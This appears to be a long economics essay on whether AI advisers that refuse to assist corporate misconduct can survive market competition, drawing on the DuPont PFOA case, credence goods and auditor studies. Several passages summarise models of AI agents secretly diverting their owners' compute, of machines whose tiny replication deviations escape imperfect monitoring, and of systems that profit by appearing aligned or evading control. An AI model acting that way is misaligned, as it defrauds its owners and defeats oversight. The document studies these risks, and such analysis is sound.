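The legal cost of pollution can already be much larger than $5 million. According to Mirova's summary, the average fine or damage award in environmental cases with data on penalties was $13.2 million, and the average bill for cleanup and compliance was $93.6 million. But some of the money spent on compliance isn't really a penalty. A factory that installs a required filter five years late pays what it would have paid anyway, after keeping the money for five years.

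### Evidence from firms that got caught

These estimates of R come only from firms that got caught, so they might overstate what misconduct usually costs. Serious wrongdoing attracts more attention than minor wrongdoing, so the average caught firm has probably done something worse than charge a misleading fee. Armour and colleagues mention a study of a broader range of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

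Other errors make misconduct look less costly than it is. Of the 384 firms behind the figure of 7.5, 190 failed or left the stock market before their cases ended, and the figure could not include losses after their shares stopped trading. Firms with the most to lose from a scandal may also behave well for that reason, and so hardly appear in the data. A private bank that depends on its clients' trust might lose far more from misconduct than the average offender in the study did.

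Hidden misconduct can be expensive too. Dyck and colleagues use an estimate that an undetected fraud costs a firm 11% of its market value and a detected one 25%. Employees who know about a fraud may demand high pay to keep quiet, and concealment can require bad business decisions. The Japanese camera maker Olympus hid a $730 million loss for 20 years, partly through bad acquisitions that cost it another $300 million. The refusal rule leaves out such costs unless the client subtracts them from G.

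For a minor deception by an ordinary firm, the estimates probably overstate the cost of misconduct. A modest error would be enough to reverse the result for the lender. With the other numbers unchanged, refusing pays only if the reputational penalty is at least $28.3 million, or about 5.7 times the legal cost. The factory's result is more robust, since nothing suggests that less typical firms suffer a large reputational penalty for harming third parties.

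### DuPont's decision in 1984

Outsiders rarely see the numbers a company had when it chose to do harm. Lawsuits against DuPont, one of America's largest chemical companies, made thousands of its internal documents public, and Shapira and Zingales used them to reconstruct one such choice.

DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984 it knew that PFOA was toxic and built up in human blood, and it had just found the chemical in the local drinking water. Executives met to consider three options: stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favored stopping. The executives carried on as before, and the company later more than doubled production.

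An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in total in 1984 values. Shapira and Zingales put the harm to local people's health at $369 million or more, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people most exposed. For society, the incinerator was clearly worth building.

For DuPont it was less obvious. The company eventually paid about $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and medical studies, but nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. At the interest rates of 1984, those payments were worth only about $100 million at the time of the decision. Taking the reputational penalty as zero, the incinerator was worth buying only if the chance of exposure was above

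19 ÷ 100 = 19%.

Shapira and Zingales think the executives would have put the chance lower than that. When regulators offered chemical companies a partial amnesty in 1991 for risks they had failed to report, companies submitted 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. That is good evidence that companies routinely withheld such information. Shapira and Zingales also list four unlikely events that led to the large settlements, including the arrival of an experienced corporate lawyer on the victims' side and a new legal doctrine in West Virginia. They calculate that if each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%. This second argument is weaker, because 6% is the chance of one particular route to exposure, and there may have been others. For example, an employee of 3M, which supplied the PFOA, reported concerns about the chemical to regulators.

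Whether the pollution was profitable depends on the alternative. It turned out to be worse for DuPont than buying the incinerator, because the company was caught and paid about five times what the incinerator would have cost. But it was more profitable than giving up PFOA, even after the penalties, because the profits at stake were worth roughly $1.1 billion in 1984. An adviser that refused to help with anything involving PFOA would therefore have asked DuPont to give up those profits, while one that refused only to help release PFOA untreated, and suggested the incinerator, would have asked the company to spend $19 million on it.

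An AI adviser might also make misconduct more likely to be punished, because it can leave a record. A DuPont lawyer complained in emails that the company would rather save money than do what was right, and those emails helped the victims win punitive damages. The company had held workshops to teach employees not to write such things down. If a client asks an AI adviser about dumping waste, is refused and does it anyway, the log may later prove that the client knew about the harm. That raises the expected cost of ignoring the refusal, but it also gives such clients a reason to prefer an adviser that keeps no logs.

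### Delay and the people who decide

DuPont's penalties lost about nine-tenths of their weight because they came so late. A payment t years away, at an interest rate of i, is worth only 1/(1 + i)^t as much today, so the refusal rule becomes

p × (F + R) ÷ (1 + i)^t > G.

Suppose the lender earns its $10 million right away, but exposure would come ten years later. At an interest rate of 8%, the expected cost of $12.75 million is worth only $5.9 million today, so refusing no longer pays. Refusing pays only if exposure would come within about three years. Borrowers may well notice a misleading fee that soon, but a chemical may not make people ill for decades. Courts could offset the delay by charging interest from the date of the harm, and Shapira and Zingales recommend changing the rules on interest for this reason.

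Delay matters even more to managers, who may leave before any misconduct is exposed. Suppose the lender's 30% chance of exposure is spread evenly over 20 years, and its chief executive expects to stay for five. The chance of a scandal in those five years is 7.5%. The expected cost to the firm over that period is about $3.2 million, even without discounting, while the $10 million from the fee counts toward this year's bonus.

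Shapira and Zingales looked for signs that DuPont's leaders had suffered personally. By 2003, when serious press coverage began, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired, and the press hadn't linked the other ten to the affair. Of the executives who sent or received the internal documents, only the chief medical officer appeared in the coverage, and that officer wasn't among the business executives who had made the decision. Charles Holliday, who ran the company for most of the 2000s, wrote a book on the business case for sustainable development and later chaired the boards of Bank of America and Shell. DuPont scored highly on environmental and governance measures during these years.

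So even when refusing would make the lender's shareholders better off, it can make the manager who chooses the adviser worse off.

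## When competition favors ethical conduct

A manager who profits from a misleading fee may leave before anyone finds out, but the firm bears the consequences. If such firms shrink while more honest ones grow, competition could spread ethical conduct even if no manager is trying to be good. The third premise of the argument for aligned advisers relies on this market selection.

### How markets select

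Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of them chose wisely. Alchian argued that markets work in a similar way. Firms that make a profit survive and those that lose money disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, not as well as possible.

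Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used the same idea to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. Firms that fall far short of maximum profit tend to lose money and close, so economists can treat the rest as if they maximized profit deliberately. The defense matters because most economic models assume that firms maximize profit with full knowledge of their technology and prices (Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*).

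Even where ethical conduct raises profit, market selection spreads that conduct only if differences between firms last. If a lender is honest one year and dishonest the next, its growth spreads neither honesty nor dishonesty. Profits must also lead to growth, and a firm that pays all its profit to its owners does not grow. Finally, conditions must stay the same long enough for selection to take effect. Alchian wrote that new conditions change which firms dominate if those conditions last "very long".

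A rough calculation suggests how long that could be. By the estimates given earlier, a firm whose ethics score is one standard deviation higher earns at most about 0.5 percentage points more on its assets each year (a correlation of .10 times a standard deviation of 5 points). Suppose that ethics causes all of this, that every firm reinvests its whole profit, and that the ethical firms start with 10% of an industry's assets. The ratio of their assets to everyone else's must rise ninefold before they own half the industry. At 0.5% a year, that takes

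ln 9 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 440 years.

Differences in growth would reduce the market share of lenders that refuse to charge the misleading fee just as slowly. The fee brings in $2 million a year for a lender with $1 billion in assets, which adds 0.2 percentage points to its return. If the lenders that refuse to charge it started with half the market, their share would take about 1,100 years to fall to a tenth of the market.

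Bankruptcy and imitation are much faster. A lender that earns 0.1% on its assets would lose money every year if it gave up a fee worth 0.2%, and it might close within a few years. Rivals can copy a profitable fee within months. But they copy what they can see, and a new source of income is easier to see than an avoided lawsuit. So MacAskill and Davidson's view that competition constrains conduct only loosely is plausible for firms with comfortable profits, but much less plausible for firms that barely break even.

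Luck also makes it hard to tell why a company survived. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a century may therefore owe its survival to good conduct, to bad conduct that nobody noticed, or to chance.

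### What keeps a seller honest

The standard explanation of why a seller might stay honest without any law comes from Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) and Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). Buyers can't check quality before they buy, but they find out afterwards and never return to a seller who cheated them. They pay a trusted seller a premium, meaning a price somewhat above its costs. The seller stays honest if

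premium per period ÷ interest rate > one-time gain from cheating.

The left side is the present value of an endless stream of premiums. Suppose borrowers' trust earns the lender an extra $1 million a year. At an interest rate of 5%, that stream is worth $20 million. The misleading fee would bring in $10 million once, but borrowers would then understand the fee and the lender would lose the premium. The lender therefore makes more money by being honest.

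The lost premiums are a large part of what an event study measures as the reputational penalty, so the chance of exposure matters here too. If the lender has only a 30% chance of getting caught, cheating costs it $6 million on average, and it should charge the fee. To keep the lender honest, the premium would have to be at least

$10 million × 0.05 ÷ 0.3 ≈ $1.7 million a year.

Competition can undermine this arrangement because rivals have good reason to undercut the above-cost price that an honest seller needs. If they push the lender's premium down to $400,000 a year, its reputation is worth only $8 million, and cheating pays even if exposure is certain. Klein and Leffler argue that sensible buyers distrust a price that is too low to keep the seller honest. Firms then compete in other ways, such as by spending on a brand name that would become worthless after a scandal. In Shapiro's version,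 a new firm has to sell good products at a loss until buyers trust it, and the later premium is its return on that investment. Either way, firms earn only ordinary profits over their lifetimes but would still lose money if they were caught cheating.

This is a good argument that competition can protect borrowers, as long as they find out about the fee and can go elsewhere. An AI developer that sells to thousands of clients is in a similar position, since it would lose future sales if its adviser cheated them. But the people downstream of the factory can't withdraw a premium, because they don't pay one.

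The economist Robert Frank made a broader case in a 1996 essay, *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?* He accepted that responsible conduct often raises costs, but argued that a responsible firm can recover them from people who prefer to deal with it. Customers may pay more, suppliers may trust it in situations that no contract covers, and staff may accept lower pay. When Frank surveyed graduating students at Cornell, most said they would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes, and would want much more money to work for Camel.

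By Frank's argument, competition can protect third parties whom a firm could safely ignore, because its employees may care about them. If 500 workers would each accept $2,000 a year less to work at a clean factory, the factory can spend up to $1 million a year more than its competitors on waste disposal without falling behind. This works only if the workers know what happens to the waste and enough of them care. The advantage would also shrink if AI agents took over their jobs, because ethical conduct doesn't make an agent cheaper to run.

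### When cheating cuts costs

Suppose several factories make identical paint. Each can costs $19 to make if they dump their waste in the river and $20 if they dispose of it properly. While paint sells for $23, an owner who cares about the river can dispose of the waste properly and still earn $3 a can. If rivals that dump cut their price to $19.50, the clean factory loses 50 cents on every can it sells at that price. Its owner can start dumping, leave the business, or look for buyers who will pay extra for paint made without dumping.

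William Baumol concluded in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue* (1991) that the closer a market comes to perfect competition, the less a firm can spend on good works that don't pay for themselves, because a rival that skips them can undercut it. Charging every factory for its pollution would remove the problem, since dumping would no longer be cheaper.

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) described a milder version that affects even firms in no danger of closing. He assumed that owners will give up more money to act ethically when they are richer. When rivals cut costs by unethical means, prices fall and so does the ethical owner's income, which makes the owner less willing to make that sacrifice. Shleifer used this to explain the spread of child labor and corruption, and argued that competition also helped to spread inflated executive pay, manipulated earnings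 and commercial ventures by universities. He did not claim that all of these practices are harmful on balance, but he argued that people who blame them on greed overlook the role of competition.

Shleifer's discussion of corruption shows which misconduct competition is likely to spread. If a customs official takes a small bribe to waive a large tariff, the importer's costs fall. Both of them gain, so neither complains, and other importers have to pay bribes too or lose business. If an official instead demands a bribe for a permit the firm is already entitled to, the firm's costs rise, and it has a reason to go to the police. An AI adviser that helps a client dump waste is like the customs official, because it and the client both gain and the victim isn't present. The same logic applies when firms choose their own inspectors, and field evidence suggests they favor lenient ones.

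Even conduct that harms counterparties can spread for a while. During the technology bubble of the late 1990s, many young companies funded their operations by issuing shares. If rivals inflated their earnings, an honest company had to raise money at a lower share price and might not have survived until investors learned the truth. Investors punish false accounts severely in the end, but this can happen too late to help honest competitors.

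Shleifer still expects competition to be good for ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies are more willing to pay for ethical conduct, partly through law enforcement. He may well be right about whole societies over decades, but that doesn't help a paint factory that has to match its rivals' prices this year. Shleifer also observes that public pressure works better on companies like Nike, which earn enough profit from their brands to afford a concession.

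In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) prove that under fairly general conditions, intense competition doesn't change the conduct of profitable suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences. One reason is that a firm under pressure can lower its price instead of its standards. However, competition may force unusually ethical suppliers to lower their standards. If so, clients with very strict AI advisers would be among those under the most pressure to lower theirs.

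### Experiments on markets and morals

Laboratory experiments can test whether competition changes how people behave, but they are too short to show whether ethical firms shrink. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people a choice between 10 euros and the life of a surplus laboratory mouse. When people decided alone, 46% took the money and let the mouse die. When a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split 20 euros, and any deal killed the mouse, 72% of sellers accepted 10 euros or less. In a market with several buyers and sellers, 76% did.

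Most of the decline in moral behavior came from bargaining with one other person, and adding competitors made little further difference. The bargaining also went on for several rounds, while people who decided alone chose only once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later found that this repetition, rather than trading, could account for the decline. The mouse experiment is therefore weaker evidence against markets than it first appeared.

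*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), by Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao, is closer to the case of the paint factory. Sellers could make a cheap product that took money from a third person, or a more expensive one that did less harm. In Switzerland, many sellers offered the harmless version and many buyers paid extra for it, even when the researchers added sellers or gave buyers less information. The harmful product was more common in China, although outside the market people there showed just as much concern for others. In both countries, buyers cared less about the third person than people did when they made a similar choice on their own.

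So customers sometimes protect third parties voluntarily, which the theory of reputation doesn't predict for purely selfish buyers. But the buyers in the experiment knew that a cheaper product could cost somebody else money. Customers outside the experiment often don't know about such harms. Few people who buy paint, for example, know what the factory did with its waste.

Results like these depend heavily on how researchers set up the experiment, so Christoph Huber and colleagues asked many research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally. *Competition and moral behavior* (2023) pooled 45 of the designs, with more than 18,000 participants. Competition had a small negative effect on moral behavior, about 0.09 standard deviations. If the behavior follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person facing competition would behave worse than a randomly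 chosen person without it about 52% of the time. The effects also varied considerably between designs, so no single experiment can settle the question. Competition doesn't seem to change people's characters much, and the stronger reason to worry about it is still that it can make good conduct unaffordable.

### Biased advisers competing for one user

A more hopeful model concerns a user who can choose among several AI advisers, all biased. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system aims at the patient's health but adds a bonus for its sponsor's drug. If every drug has one manufacturer and every manufacturer sponsors a system, each drug gets one bonus. The average of the systems' goals is then the patient's health plus a constant, so the biases cancel out.

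The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals comes close to the user's own:

user's goal ≈ w₁ × (adviser 1's goal) + … + wₖ × (adviser k's goal) + constant,

where none of the weights is negative. This is much easier to satisfy than the requirement that any single adviser be unbiased, and it gets easier as more varied advisers enter the market.

Suppose the doctor tests all the systems and then signs up with the best one. If the best system's advice were much worse than unbiased advice, the weighted average of all the systems' goals would also be lower than under unbiased advice. At least one company would therefore do better by offering unbiased advice and winning the doctor's business. Such poor advice can't last in equilibrium, where no company gains by changing its system. Collina and colleagues prove similar results for users who consult every adviser before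 each decision, but those results require further assumptions about what the user can learn.

A bias that all the advisers share doesn't cancel out. If the drug companies' systems all favor drugs over exercise, so will every weighted average of them. The doctor also has to tell good advice from bad, which is doubtful, since language models trained to win over audiences have become more deceptive. To check the main condition, Collina and colleagues wrote a prompt to represent a person's ethical views, had a language model rephrase it 100 times, and compared the resulting judgments on 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best mixture of the rephrased versions matched the original much better than any single version did. They found the same when they used AI models' answers to opinion polls to approximate those of real people. The polls are more relevant to actual markets, because the rephrased prompts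 differed from the original only in small, accidental ways.

This model covers only alignment with the user. If the user is a factory manager who doesn't care about the river, under competition the manager gets advice as useful as a perfectly loyal adviser's, including advice on where to dump waste.

### Agents that owners can't fully monitor

Clients can't choose the best AI agent as easily when they can't see what each one is doing. In Pinter's model, prices partly discourage agents from diverting their owners' computing capacity, but this effect weakens as diversion raises the risk of a loss to the whole economy. Suppose such a loss would destroy half of all output. If widespread diversion raises its probability from 10% to 40%, the share of income that firms expect to keep falls from 95% to 80%. An agent's reward for useful work then falls by about 16%, while its reward for diversion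 stays the same, so it diverts more.

Because of this feedback, the same economy can settle into either a state with little diversion or a much worse one. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, since the answers were in effect guesses about how much systems like the models themselves would cheat, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

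Pinter also finds that monitoring can partly offset its own benefits. If all firms check their agents more carefully, the firms get more useful work from them, so they want more labor and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which gives agents a new reason to divert capacity. A coordinated shift of spending from new AI capacity to checking can still leave people better off. The model is mainly about user alignment, because the agents cheat their owners, but each owner also suffers from risks created by other firms' agents.

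Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a much bleaker result. In their model economy, software divides each machine's output between new machines and goods for people, and every new machine carries a copy of that software. In an efficient economy, each machine makes exactly one replacement and spends the rest of its output on goods. Occasionally, a copying error creates a machine that makes slightly more than one new machine. Owners can't rewrite the software, but they control how much electricity each machine gets.

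If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines that make too many copies can have a price of zero. Their owners then have little reason to power them, so the faulty software doesn't spread. If buyers can't observe the software at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity, so the faulty ones multiply until machines make only more machines and people consume nothing. Ely and Szentes prove that even slightly imperfect monitoring leads to this outcome in the long run.

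Their proof compares a faulty machine's advantage with its chance of giving itself away. A machine that makes h copies grows in number by a factor of at least

h × (chance that its output looks normal)

in each generation. For example, suppose monitoring errors never exceed 5% and become steadily rarer toward that limit. A machine that makes 1.001 copies would look abnormal about once in 5,000 times, so its numbers grow by a factor of at least 1.001 × 0.9998 ≈ 1.0008. After 10,000 generations, there would be about 3,000 times as many such machines relative to normal ones. A machine that makes 1.04 copies would look abnormal about a third of the time, and the market might well eliminate it. Prices can therefore stop large errors while missing very small ones, which then accumulate.

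The result depends on the largest monitoring errors being vanishingly rare. If all errors up to 5% were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.001 copies would look abnormal 1% of the time, which could more than cancel its 0.1% advantage. The proof would then fail, and the efficient economy might survive. The model also has no regulators, and nobody in it repairs the software. Still, real markets could plausibly have this weakness. An AI adviser that recommends slightly more AI spending than each client needs could spread for years before anyone noticed. The victims are owners and consumers, so this too is mostly a failure of user alignment.

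*The Selfish Machine* responds to the general worry that AI systems will evolve to be selfish. People choose which systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, and they may choose docile and obedient ones even in a ruthless market. This argument is strong for traits that people can see, but less reassuring about the tiny deviations in Ely and Szentes' model, which people can't see when they choose machines. Docility is also a form of user alignment, and a docile adviser would help the lender write its misleading fee.

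### People who have no place in the market

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang 2026) models an economy in which people are in much the same position as the residents downstream of the factory. They don't buy or sell anything, and they can't punish anyone. AI agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, and a barley farm and a hops farm must trade to brew beer. Each agent decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in new farms. New farms go mostly to the agents that invested the most, and each new farm inherits its owner's constitution, a short list of written principles. Giving beer to humans therefore slows an agent's growth, and simple altruists lose out to selfish agents.

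Agents can protect humans by refusing to trade with other agents that don't share. But this protection doesn't last, because while everyone shares, an agent loses nothing by dropping its rule against selfish partners. Once enough agents have dropped the rule, others can safely stop sharing. To prevent this, agents can follow a recursive rule, which also rejects partners that don't follow the same rule. Chassang proves that a population of such strict enforcers can drive out a few selfish intruders.

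A population of enforcers can't withstand a steady supply of selfish agents, however. Suppose enforcers give away half their beer and trade only with each other, while selfish agents give away nothing and can trade only with other selfish agents. If u is the selfish share of the population, an average enforcer invests (1 − u)/2 and an average selfish agent invests u. These are equal at u = 1/3, so selfish agents can take over with only a third of the population, but enforcers need two-thirds to win it back. Chassang proposes a more pragmatic enforcer that gives generously and rejects selfish partners only when its own kind is a large majority. Otherwise, it behaves selfishly to survive.

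Chassang tested these ideas by having a language model run 100 farms for 100 rounds, ten times for each founding constitution. The model also revised the constitutions after every round, so principles could change or disappear. The pragmatic version was a little more generous in the simulation than in the theory, and still gave humans some beer in bad conditions.

| Founding constitution | Beer brewed | Beer given to humans | Share given | Trades completed |
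|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Share, and reject partners who don't | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Strict recursive rule | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic recursive rule | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Humans got the most beer under the pragmatic rule, but sharing declined over time under all four constitutions. Enforcing the strict rule also reduced production. Farms with that rule brewed 23% less beer than simple altruists, so humans got hardly any more than under the weaker rule against selfish partners.

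This model of social alignment suggests how a market could protect people outside it. Paint shops would have to reject factories that dump, and other firms would have to reject shops that buy from those factories. An adviser might also do more good by refusing only when enough rivals' advisers refuse too, although that would leave victims unprotected when refusals are rare. All of this requires agents to know each other's real principles. Chassang assumes they can read each other's constitutions, but acknowledges that it may be difficult to check whether an agent follows its constitution.

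In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) give humans something to offer in return. They compare "lineages" of AI systems, each made up of many copies that share the same software and infrastructure. An aligned copy spends some of its resources on a service to humans, such as public health, which leaves less for making new copies. Healthier people may be better customers, but every lineage gains from that, including those that did nothing to help, so the shared benefit can't give the aligned lineage an advantage.

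Alignment can still spread if humans reward it selectively. If the rewards cover its cost, selection favors full alignment. Even if they don't, alignment can act as insurance, because a single failure may disable a whole lineage at once, and humans may prefer to restore copies that have served them well. When humans offer only this kind of help, the share of aligned behavior that grows fastest is

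p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h)/(2s − 1),

with negative results counting as zero and results above one counting as one. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and c is the fraction of its resources that an aligned copy gives up. Humans restore aligned copies with probability s and self-serving ones with probability 1 − s. The lineage's own ability to recover, relative to what humans can do for it, is h.

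Suppose p is 2% and c is 10%. If humans always restore the right copies and the lineage can't recover by itself, selection favors aligned behavior 20% of the time. That share falls to about 15% if humans restore the right copies 95% of the time, and to zero if they do so 85% of the time. It is also zero if humans are always right but the lineage can recover by itself about a fifth as well as humans could restore it. The insurance is therefore fragile, and it disappears as AI systems become better able to recover without humans.

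In Lo and Zhao's model, which also concerns social alignment, humans have a free-rider problem of their own. Everyone benefits when someone works out which systems are aligned and which are self-serving, so people are tempted to leave that work to others. Stronger penalties for bad behavior don't necessarily solve this. If people judge AI systems imperfectly, a severe penalty can make looking aligned, or evading control, more profitable than being aligned.

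*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a related model in which the conduct that competition favors depends on how often the environment rewards it. Copies of an agent each choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%, and copies that choose the unrewarded action leave no successors. If every copy always completes the task, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

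Real markets rarely wipe out everyone who makes the wrong choice, and in a less extreme model the best mixture would be different. But Brennan and colleagues' general point is that selection can favor only the conduct that the environment rewards, and that applies to AI advisers too. Some of the advisers that refuse to design misleading fees should survive if borrowers or regulators punish such fees every few years. But if nobody ever traces the factory's waste, advisers that refuse to help with dumping leave no successors, because dumping is rewarded in every generation.

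## What happened to human advisers and inspectors who could say no

Clients have long paid people for judgments they might not want to hear. A mechanic inspects a car and may fail it, an auditor measures a factory's pollution, a rating agency grades a company's debt, and a financial adviser may have to advise a client against a favorite investment. They are the closest precedent for an AI adviser that refuses, and researchers have measured how competition and pay affect their honesty.

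### Services that buyers can't judge

A shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine after drinking it, two examples from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced another category, the credence good, whose quality the buyer can't easily judge even afterwards. After a car repair, for example, the owner knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed all the new parts. Buyers of such services worry about paying for work that they didn't need or that the expert never did (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, 2006).

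Advice is often a credence good too. When an AI adviser refuses to draft the misleading fee, the lender can't tell whether the refusal is prudent or overcautious.

Inspections are slightly different because a car owner sees at once whether the car passed, and many owners care about nothing else. State officials and anyone who breathes the exhaust can't judge the inspection, and they don't choose the mechanic.

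### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private stations to test cars' emissions and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by making the test easier to pass. Most stations also do repairs, which are worth far more than the test. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, needs about $2,200 of service and repairs a year.

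In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million car inspections at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and stations with more competitors were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

To measure the effect of competition, Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They then compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage and area. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. That is a small number, but only 7% of cars fail, so it means that roughly one in 80 failing cars passes instead. The average car's station had 1.59 rivals, so over the four years competition accounted for about

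28 million × 1.59 × 0.00089 ≈ 39,600

extra passes. The true number may be higher, because the first rival seems to matter about three times as much as this average suggests. The pollution involved could be considerable too, since the dirtiest 5% of cars produce about half of all emissions.

Three results make leniency the most likely explanation, rather than stations in busy areas seeing cleaner cars or learning tricks from their neighbors. First, 442 of the stations test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, so they have no customers to lose, and nearby rivals didn't make them more lenient. Second, competition had almost no effect on cars built since 2001, which are harder to help through the test. A mechanic can help a car pass by erasing its stored fault codes, but this also resets the car's self-checks, and the rules allow only one unfinished self-check on these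 cars, compared with two on cars from 1996 to 2000. Third, competition made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch stations. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't definitively prove cause and effect, because stations choose where to open.

Each extra rival raised pass rates at new stations at least three times as much as at established ones. About three-quarters of new stations stopped testing within two years, so they badly needed customers. New AI developers trying to win clients from established ones may feel the same pressure.

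### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. Auditors need technical degrees and certification, which they can lose for false reports, and they can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

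*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system at 473 factories, run with the regulator. A random half of the factories stayed under the usual rules. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

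| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Soot and dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to independent engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors mostly seem to have invented readings just low enough to be legal. The reform cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the reform, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

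Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the 0.21 drop comes from a few extremely high readings at factories under the usual system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings are genuine. Honest reports mattered because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of these factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once.

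The researchers changed everything at once, so the experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most. But reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

### Credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them, and investors use the ratings for free. Investors want accurate ratings, but issuers want high ones because a high rating makes borrowing cheaper.

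Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when Fitch grew large enough to compete with the two main rating agencies, Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Where it gained more of the market, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less informative about bond prices and defaults. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

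Becker and Milbourn doubt that issuers were shopping around for the highest rating, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. They think it more likely that competition reduced the future profits that give an agency a reason to protect its reputation.

This finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) adjusted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and S&P rated government debt higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after DBRS, a smaller and more lenient agency, gained share.

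Competition seems to improve accuracy in some related markets. Becker and Milbourn cite one study that found this for stock analysts and another that found ratings of insurance companies improved when a second agency entered the market. Stock analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts, and everyone soon learns whether a short-term forecast was right, but a bond may not come due for 20 years. Competition is therefore more likely to reward accuracy when users pay and mistakes are discovered quickly.

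Even users of credit ratings may not always want strict ones. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends", since investors don't want downgrades either.

### Financial advisers

According to *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019), financial advisers plan the finances of roughly half of American households. When they give bad advice, their own clients lose money. This is counterparty harm, so market discipline ought to work better here than it does for car exhaust.

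*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American advisers have a record of misconduct, such as a regulatory offense or a customer complaint that ended in the customer's favor. About a third of those have more than one offense. About half of offenders lose their jobs within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of the offenders who lose their jobs find another in the industry within a year, usually at a firm that pays less and employs more people with records. Out of 100 offenders, about 50 keep their jobs and another 22 find new ones, so about 72 are still advising clients a year later.

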